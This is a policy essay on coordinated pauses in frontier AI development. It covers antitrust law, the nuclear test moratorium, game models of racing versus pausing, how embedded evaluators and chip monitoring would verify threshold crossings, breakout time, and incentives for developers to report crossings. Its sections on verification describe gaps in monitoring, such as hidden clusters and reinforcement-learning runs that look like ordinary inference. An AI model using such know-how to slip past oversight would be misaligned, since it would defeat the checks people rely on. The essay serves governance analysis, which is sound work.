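Alaga and Schuett think coordinated pausing is promising, but that developers would first have to overcome practical and legal obstacles. They worry most about antitrust law. They also recognize that enforcement would be difficult, that investors might resist, and that other countries could catch up during a pause. Capabilities might also jump when the pause ends, as developers apply algorithmic improvements they made during it. Of the versions they consider, they prefer the mutual auditor and the legal requirement to the looser ones.

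### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they ordinarily condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output "per se", without considering any justification. If several companies promised one another to stop developing and releasing models, that would look a lot like an agreement to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares the four versions of coordinated pausing.

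| Version | What makes a rival stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between competitors | High, with possible per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the auditor | Lower, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's output |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Essentially none |

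The features that would make a pause work, such as commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause triggered by tests more favorably, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiff's loss. Assurances from the federal government would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

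Existing exemptions help with parts of the scheme. A 1993 statute on joint research guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for qualifying ventures, and would probably cover joint safety testing. It excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses agreed through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance to reduce risks from frontier models. The bill would protect the notification, but not obviously the pause that follows. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* considers a different approach, in which a professional body like the American Medical Association forbids its members to build unsafe AI. The paper claims only that there is a plausible argument for judging such a rule under the rule of reason, and doesn't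 predict that the rule would survive.

Companies can also ask the antitrust agencies for an opinion in advance. According to Just Security, getting one often takes months, so developers would need to ask well before anyone crossed a threshold.

Antitrust law is therefore easiest on a developer that stops alone, but that is when an honest leader loses most. A joint freeze protects the leader by keeping competitors in their existing order, as a cartel does. A statute requiring every developer to stop would remove this conflict, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, but Felstead sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon.

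### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments making a deal with each other don't have to worry about antitrust law, but no higher authority can enforce the deal. The nuclear test moratorium is a difficult precedent for such deals, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing without agreeing on how to check one another.

In early 1958 the Soviet Union called for a three-power moratorium, and at the end of March it announced that it was halting its own nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure. The timing suited Moscow, which had just finished a series of tests, while the United States was about to begin one. The Americans and the British kept testing, the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn, and by early November all three had stopped.

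They planned to negotiate a permanent ban during the pause, but the talks in Geneva stalled over how to verify underground tests. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) attributes this to Soviet fear that spies would expose the country's exaggerated claims about its weapons. A laggard that exaggerates its strength also has a reason to keep inspectors out.

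The moratorium still held for nearly three years. Then, at the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. Time's *Russia* puts the first explosion 49 hours later. More than 40 tests followed in two months.

No country could have organized such a series in two days. A US intelligence estimate written a week after the announcement, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), concluded that Moscow had probably decided in late July to test, but had been preparing the sites for many months. The moratorium banned explosions, most of which the other side could detect, but not preparations, which were much easier to hide. The estimate also left open whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret during the moratorium.

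President Kennedy authorized underground tests within days, but atmospheric tests took much longer to prepare. In *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962), his address of March 2, he announced a series that would begin in late April, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion. By his count, the United States had led by 20 to 16 in tests of a megaton or more when the moratorium began. The Soviet Union conducted 14 more that autumn, and two months after testing resumed it led by 30 to 20.

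Kennedy was defending a decision to test, and test counts are a crude measure of a lead. He conceded that the Soviet series had not by itself given Moscow superiority. But Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that a panel headed by the physicist Hans Bethe also found that the Soviet Union was catching up.

The United States could in principle have prepared too. Kennedy told the public that his government had studied keeping its laboratories on standby and found it impossible, because top scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never happen. AI developers would find it easier to stay ready. During a halt to training, their staff could improve algorithms, collect data and install chips. This work would be useful whenever the pause ended, and developers could start a very large run on the first day. A pause that covers only training would favor whoever prepared best,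 and a party that intended to break it would prepare hardest.

Better inspection might have exposed the Soviet preparations, but it would not have removed the reasons for them. The intelligence estimate lists growing technical needs, especially in missile defense, and the confrontation over Berlin. It adds that in the spring of 1961 Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes weapons establishments pushing hard for new tests throughout the moratorium. In *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, Moore found no such strong lobbying in Britain, where the government was very reluctant to resume. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

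Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" and wanted inspectors to look for preparations as well as tests. But the treaty he signed in 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal.

### Whether the leader should stop first

Amodei rejected a pause in his November essay, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He was more specific in a December 6 post on X, which International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause unilaterally, but that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it." He put the chances of such a pause at "very low",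 particularly of sustaining one for long, but added that "we should try."

Amodei's firm objection is to pausing alone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he believes a global pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported the company's view that major companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Amodei expects a slowdown instead, in which democracies would regulate the pace while chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation held China back. China might also slow down slightly by choice, because AI is a political threat to the Communist Party.

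Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would have the United States pause before it negotiates, partly to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. They think the United States will need a deal anyway, because its lead is far shorter than the time safety work will take.

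If the United States is six to twelve months ahead of China, it could pause for three months of talks and still be three to nine months ahead. But arms talks can last much longer. By Kennedy's count, three years and 353 negotiating sessions at Geneva had failed to produce a test ban. A leader that paused first would need to set a deadline, and a rival that knew the deadline could wait for it to pass.

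The history of test bans gives Lifland some support. All three powers had stopped testing within about seven months of the Soviet halt in 1958. In January 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) put off underground tests during negotiations while keeping the United States ready to resume. Those talks stalled and the tests went ahead. In June, however, Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to test in the atmosphere again, and the parties signed the treaty in August. But the side that went first in 1958 and in June 1963 gave up little, because it had recently completed a large series of tests. The other side could also see whether it kept its word. An AI leader in a close race would give up more, and its rivals would have more trouble checking that it had paused.

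*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* helps state the disagreement more exactly. In its model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses puts safety first and can still win later, but its chances fall if the other side races. If the winner raced, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state.

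If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. W is the winner's advantage, and it equals 1 if the loser gets nothing. Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. The laggard is willing to match a pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1,

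and the frontrunner is willing to pause even against a racing laggard if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these formulas and their counterparts for the other player give the following ranges for C.

| Lead (Δ) | Both race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
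| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

With a lead of 0.1 and a catastrophe 3.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, the frontrunner's expected payoff is 0.73 if both pause, 0.10 if both race and 0.05 if it pauses alone. Suppose the laggard will race unless the frontrunner pauses first. Compared with both racing, pausing first gains the frontrunner 0.63 if the laggard follows and loses it 0.05 if the laggard races anyway. The frontrunner should therefore pause first as long as it sees at least a 7 percent chance that the laggard will follow.

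A laggard that also rates the harm of losing control of AI at 3.5 would match the pause, because it gets 0.27 by matching and 0.20 by racing. If it rates the harm at only 2, it gets 0.34 by racing, so it would leave the frontrunner to pause alone. In this model, the dispute between Amodei and Lifland depends largely on how bad China's leaders think losing control of AI would be. Their public statements are weak evidence of this, and their response to a short US pause might be better evidence.

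The model leaves out the leader's option to restart if it sees its rival racing, which makes pausing first less risky than the model implies. It also leaves out the possibility that the laggard only pretends to stop, which makes pausing first riskier.

In the model, states also have a reason to agree on the terms of a matched pause before a crossing reduces uncertainty about superintelligence. If σ fell from 0.2 to 0.1 with the lead at 0.1, the cost of catastrophe needed for both sides to pause without relying on trust would rise from 1.4 to 4.3. Two states that would readily have agreed to pause before the leader's report might refuse after it.

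## Verifying the crossing and the pause

Before rivals join a matched pause, they will want proof that the leader has crossed the threshold. Once the pause begins, each party will want proof that the others have stopped. Throughout, each will want some assurance that nobody has crossed the threshold without disclosing it.

An unreported crossing is the hardest of these to check. When a developer reports a crossing, the checker knows which model to test. When everyone has agreed to pause, the checker knows when the work should have stopped and where most of it used to happen. When a developer hides a crossing, the checker has no such starting point, and a search that finds nothing doesn't rule one out. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a company is hiding a crossing, and an inspection would catch half of these cases. A clean inspection lowers the chance only to about 5 percent, and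 repeating it helps only if the inspectors look somewhere new.

| Method | A reported crossing | An unreported crossing | Work during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Can repeat the tests and read internal records | Can notice models that nobody has tested, but miss projects on systems they can't see | Can see what staff and AI agents are doing, but only at that company |
| Tests by government institutes | Can confirm what a model can do | Miss any model the developer doesn't submit | Show nothing about whether work has stopped |
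| Monitoring of chips and data centers | Shows how much computation a model took, but not what it can do | Can reveal a large training run, but miss a crossing that came from better methods | Can reveal large runs, but miss small experiments and hidden sites |
| Inspections | Can confirm that the company submitted the right model | Can search records and question staff, but only at known sites | Can check known sites, but someone must first find the hidden ones |

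### When a developer reports a crossing

A false alarm is fairly easy to expose if the threshold is a task the model can demonstrate. The developer hands over the model, and testers ask it to do the task. Government institutes are well placed to test for weapons capabilities because they can draw on classified knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

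Some thresholds, however, don't depend on what any single model can do. Anthropic's safety policy has one for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when it sees capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

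On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a report saying it did not think its newest model met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But an outsider trying to confirm the crossing would have had to check a forecast instead of repeating a test.

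METR had tried to measure the same speedup a few weeks earlier, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Both ranges include the threshold of 2, so an inspector could not have used these figures to certify whether Anthropic had crossed it.

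### What evaluators found inside Anthropic

METR's work is also the best evidence so far on whether outsiders can notice a crossing that a developer has not reported. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and how employees used AI.

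Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access, to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

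In August, Anthropic published a report saying that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

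In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

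None of this shows that Anthropic was hiding a crossing. Its central estimate was below the threshold, and it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a regulator would have wanted to know how close the call was, and only someone with access to the private report could have found out.

METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. In the opening case, a four-month delay would use up the leader's entire lead. Some of METR's delay was avoidable, because its assessors did not start until August. A permanent team could move faster, especially if it had to warn a regulator privately within days instead of waiting to publish.

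Outsiders also have to trust METR for much of its assessment. METR says it could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance. That is a reasonable aim, but a rival deciding whether to stop its own work would see METR's conclusions without much of the evidence behind them.

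A company determined to deceive its evaluators could run a project with separate staff on systems the evaluators could not reach, or choose friendlier evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess, and METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. A firm with that much at stake in the relationship has less reason to find fault. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Other developers have also pledged in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators,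 but the value of that pledge depends on similar details of access, reporting and funding.

### Whether paused work has stopped

Embedded evaluators can see whether a company's researchers are still working on a more capable model. In countries where no company would admit them, outsiders have to rely mostly on the chips. A large data center is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and the chips' activity can show roughly what they are being used for. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that produces evidence of what it has done, and protection for whistleblowers. It says companies' own reports don't replace outside checks.

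AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is optimistic about combining such records with on-site inspectors who question employees and examine the hardware. It compares starting an unapproved training run to taking off in a plane without an air-traffic controller noticing.

That comparison is fair for a very large run at a known site, but poor for reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computation to generate attempts at a task. On a power meter, this can look much like a model answering customers, which most pauses would allow. Researchers can also test better algorithms on a few chips, or get more out of an existing model by giving it better tools. With better tools, a model could even cross a threshold during the pause without any further training.

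### How long a cheat needs

Inspectors do not have to catch a violation immediately. They have to catch it while the other side can still do something about it. Breakout time is how long a party that breaks a pause needs to gain a decisive advantage. If D is the time it takes to detect the violation and ℓ is the time it takes to respond, a pause protects those who keep it only if

D + ℓ < breakout time.

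Suppose a secret program needs six months to reach its goal and inspectors discover it after four. The others then have two months to agree on what the evidence means and restart their own work. If their governments need three months for that, the pause fails even though the inspectors found the program before it finished. The one-year margin in the nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to leave time for both detection and response.

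Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how breakout time changes during an AI pause. Breakout time is how long a follower advancing in secret would need to pass a leader that has stopped. In Gan's illustrative scenario, two countries pause with the follower six months behind. At first, the follower would get 81 percent of its progress by picking up what the leader has already worked out. It can learn less this way as it gets closer, so closing the six-month gap would take 12 months.

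The countries then play a game in which each can pay for a shared monitoring system and agree to pause, or refuse and race. If they agree, each secretly decides whether to comply. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to control of the technology. The countries split the value of control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

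| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0. With monitoring, each gets 2.5 if both keep the pause. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does find out in time, it restarts, and each gets 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

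If the monitors would discover a secret program at an average rate of m per month, and there are w months in which to respond, the chance of discovering it in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

With 12 months available, m has to be about 0.032, so discovery would take 31 months on average. In Gan's example, that much monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so the agreement still leaves each better off.

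Such a low rate of discovery may be enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed in breaking out 68 percent of the time. Even if the countries spent their whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed about half the time. Deterrence also relies on governments weighing the odds as the game assumes. A government that values control more highly than its rivals realize may cheat anyway.

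### Why time runs out

During the pause, capabilities stand still, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A country that starts cheating later therefore closes the same gap faster, so the monitors have less time to catch it.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
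|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After 18.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, even though the leader has the same lead as when the pause began. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret program would be fast enough at the start, but too slow a year later. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a verified pause between the United States and China that would run from 2035 to 2040.

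The agreement would end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9 if there were a two-month delay in responding, or if computing power doubled every three months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. The countries could also promise to do the same safety research and let each other check it. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. With the same reduction in the game, cooperation stays worthwhile until month 25.5.

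Close rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement could start. If the two countries are level, whichever cheats is ahead immediately, and how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead the cheater needs for it to be decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the cheater needs 12 months' worth of progress, but never begins if it needs only six.

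Very high danger can also weaken deterrence. Gan's scenario implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start, compared with 40 percent in the game. With the scenario's figures, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join a race that would probably destroy both. The rival knows this, so the prospect of being caught doesn't deter it. The threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing safer. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

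The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. In the game, a follower also wins once it passes the paused leader. Yet in the same scenario, the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A temporary lead is decisive only if a country can use it for something, such as a crippling cyberattack. But for breakout time to shorten, chips only need to keep accumulating while capabilities stand still. A pause that also limited new chips would slow this shortening, but inspectors would have to verify that limit too.

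### What inspectors might learn

In Gan's game, monitoring uses resources but doesn't expose the monitored side's secrets. Real inspections can, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons. An agreement needs enough transparency to assure each side that the other is complying, but the same transparency can show an enemy where a country is weak or what to attack. If reassuring one side takes more transparency than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

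An inspector who can tell whether a data center is training a new AI model may also learn how the model works, how well the site protects its weights and which buildings to bomb. The leader could therefore lose part of its lead without losing any time. In the starting case, where a month of lead is worth 10 and stopping is worth 15, a freeze gave the leader every reason to report. If inspectors' knowledge then reached its rivals and saved them two months of work, the leader would lose 20 by reporting, and would report only if concealment carried at least a 5 percent chance of discovery. If the knowledge saved them four months, the chance would have to be at least 25 percent.

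The exposure would also shorten the period in which Gan finds cooperation worthwhile. If each country lost 0.5 in security by admitting inspectors, regardless of how much monitoring they did, that period would end just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

Engineers have proposed ways to limit what inspectors learn. Nuclear specialists have built devices called information barriers, which measure a sealed container and show only whether it holds a warhead. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers two similar ideas for AI. With confidential computing, chips run a program in a protected area and issue a signed statement identifying the program without revealing the data. With mutual verification, both sides examine the hardware and code that do the checking, since the host might have rigged them and the inspectors might have bugged them. As a common safeguard, the host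 supplies several identical devices, and the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart.

These methods protect secrets at sites that inspectors already know about, but they can't find unknown sites. Finding those requires a search, which reveals more because inspectors have to see things that turn out to be irrelevant. The trade-off between verification and secrecy is therefore worst for unreported crossings, which are also the hardest to check.

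### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a state can secretly break a ban when the parties choose to reveal almost nothing. The convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and, at about the same time, set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that secretly worked on such weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

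Detection and response both failed after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a large Soviet city, in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly voiced its suspicion of a leak but could not prove it. The Biological Weapons Convention allowed a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

Most of what the West learned about Biopreparat came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but the visitors knew what to look for and left convinced that the program was huge. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

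The case partly supports Coe and Vaynman. Vaccine laboratories and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment, so inspectors would have had to examine a great deal of legitimate work. When governments later negotiated an inspection system for the treaty, the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would endanger national security and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. But fear of exposure doesn't fully explain why there were no inspections in 1972. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and thought they had little military value, so it was willing to sign a treaty it could not verify. Governments are unlikely to accept an unverifiable agreement on AI as readily.

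The lack of inspections may also have helped the program's leaders justify it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said he believed the United States was secretly doing the same until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no such program. Openness can thus protect a compliant state by removing one of its rival's reasons to cheat.

A large AI training run would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But research into better algorithms can take place in an ordinary office and, like Biopreparat's work, looks much like permitted research to a visitor.

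### The draft agreement from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement that tries to cover both the chips and the research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The halt would begin when the agreement took effect, not when someone reported a crossing, so inspectors would measure computation instead of capabilities.

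The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would prevent anyone from training a similar model from scratch.

To enforce these limits, governments would first find existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to those sites until chips could securely report their own activity. Scher and colleagues think such reporting is still at an early stage, and that owners could probably defeat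 it if inspectors did not know where the chips were.

The limit is so low because chips are so fast. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would pass 10^22 operations in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10^24. To get there sooner, a cheat would have to link many hidden clusters. Ten would take six months if linking them caused no loss of efficiency.

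Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, work that takes 16 chips today would take about five in a year and less than one in three years. They therefore propose banning research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

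Scher and colleagues openly discuss the agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. Verification might leak sensitive information, and governments could misuse their power to monitor computing and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

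They also concede that leaving existing chips in use might make breakout time too short. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI it already uses safely. They hope that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Gan's clock makes it less likely that these would be enough if factories keep adding chips, since every new chip would shorten the time to stop a government that seized its monitored data centers and started training.

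Verification would be even harder for a conditional pause, which starts only once someone has built a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues want to stop before that point, partly because inspectors would otherwise have to control how people use the model as well as how they train new ones. If the model could do AI research, a party could break the pause just by running it. To tell banned research from ordinary use, inspectors might have to read what the model was working on, the kind of information companies and governments most want to keep secret.

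## Making a report cheaper than silence

Inspectors will miss some crossings, so a leader that hides one has a fair chance of getting away with it. The rules therefore have to make reporting a crossing a better choice for the leader than trying to hide it.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the basic condition under which people will report their own ordinary offenses, as they do under some environmental and safety rules. Suppose the fine for a chemical spill is $100,000 and the authorities catch one spill in five. A factory that keeps quiet expects to pay $20,000 on average. If the fine for a reported spill is $20,000 or slightly less, a factory that cares only about its average cost will report. A spill still costs the factory about the same, so it has no more reason to spill than before.

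The authorities also save the effort of catching anyone who reports, so an AI regulator with few inspectors could send them all to companies that had reported nothing. Kaplow and Shavell's second advantage is that people who report swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one, which appeals to anyone who dislikes risk. But a leader that thinks it is about to win the race may prefer to risk being caught.

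Crossing a threshold is not an offense, and the resulting pause is meant to give time for safety work, but it still sets the leader back, as a fine would. A developer that reports its crossing has to pause, while one that hides it pauses only if someone finds out. If both pauses would be the same length and there were no other penalty, the leader would expect to lose less by staying silent unless discovery was certain.

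Suppose instead that the regulator pauses a developer for three months if the developer reports crossing the threshold, and for twelve if someone else exposes it. Rivals keep working, so the developer loses a month of its lead for each month it is paused. If it reports, it loses three months. If it hides the crossing, its expected loss is twelve months multiplied by the chance of discovery, so it does better to report if that chance is above 3/12, or 25 percent.

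| Pause after a report | Pause after exposure | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 100% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 25% |
| 3 months | 24 months | 12.5% |

The leaky secret described earlier had a 26 percent chance of getting out within six months, just above the 25 percent needed to favor reporting under the three-month and twelve-month pauses. The leader may also benefit from stopping promptly. If that benefit is worth 15 units, or a month and a half of lead, the chance needed halves to 12.5 percent.

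### Lighter terms and heavier penalties

A regulator cannot shorten a pause as freely as it can reduce a fine. If the safety work takes six months, a developer that restarts after three still has an unsafe model. The regulator could keep the pause at six months for reporters and extend it to two years for concealers, which again would deter concealment only if the chance of discovery were at least 25 percent. But a two-year pause would probably put a frontier company out of business, and a government that regards the company as a national asset might not enforce it. A better reward for reporting would leave the length of the pause unchanged and, for example, let reporters keep selling their older models, while concealers would lose that income too.

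The discount also has to expire. If developers can still claim it after inspectors start asking questions, they can hide a crossing and report it only when discovery looks likely. But a developer that has missed the deadline should still have some reason to report, so a discount that shrinks each week is better than one that ends all at once.

Competition authorities have long experience with such discounts. Under a leniency program, the first member of a cartel to confess usually escapes the government's fine, while the others pay. Each member must worry that another will confess first. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined 20 years of American cartel cases and found a pattern consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. A 2018 study by Park, Lee and Ahn, cited in a paper for the OECD, estimated that the US program raised the probability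 of cartels being penalized by about 65 percent. *Busted Now What* links leniency laws to a fall of 6 percentage points in the gross margins of the firms involved, against an average margin of 26 percent. This evidence from margins usefully supplements the evidence from prosecutions, because case records omit undetected cartels.

Applications to leniency programs have since declined. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, reports that they fell by 58 percent in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021. Deterrence may explain part of the fall, but Lapenta thinks this explanation is too optimistic, because studies suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected has stayed high. He also warns that authorities may move staff from their own investigations to cases that begin with a confession. Firms then have less reason to confess, because they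 are less afraid of being discovered. An AI regulator that received many honest reports could make the same mistake.

Leniency from one authority doesn't bind everyone else. *Leniency is back*, an account by the law firm Linklaters of a recent recovery in leniency applications, notes that firms with immunity from fines have still faced damages claims from customers. A developer that received a short pause in return for a report could still face lawsuits from investors, and rivals could rush to overtake it.

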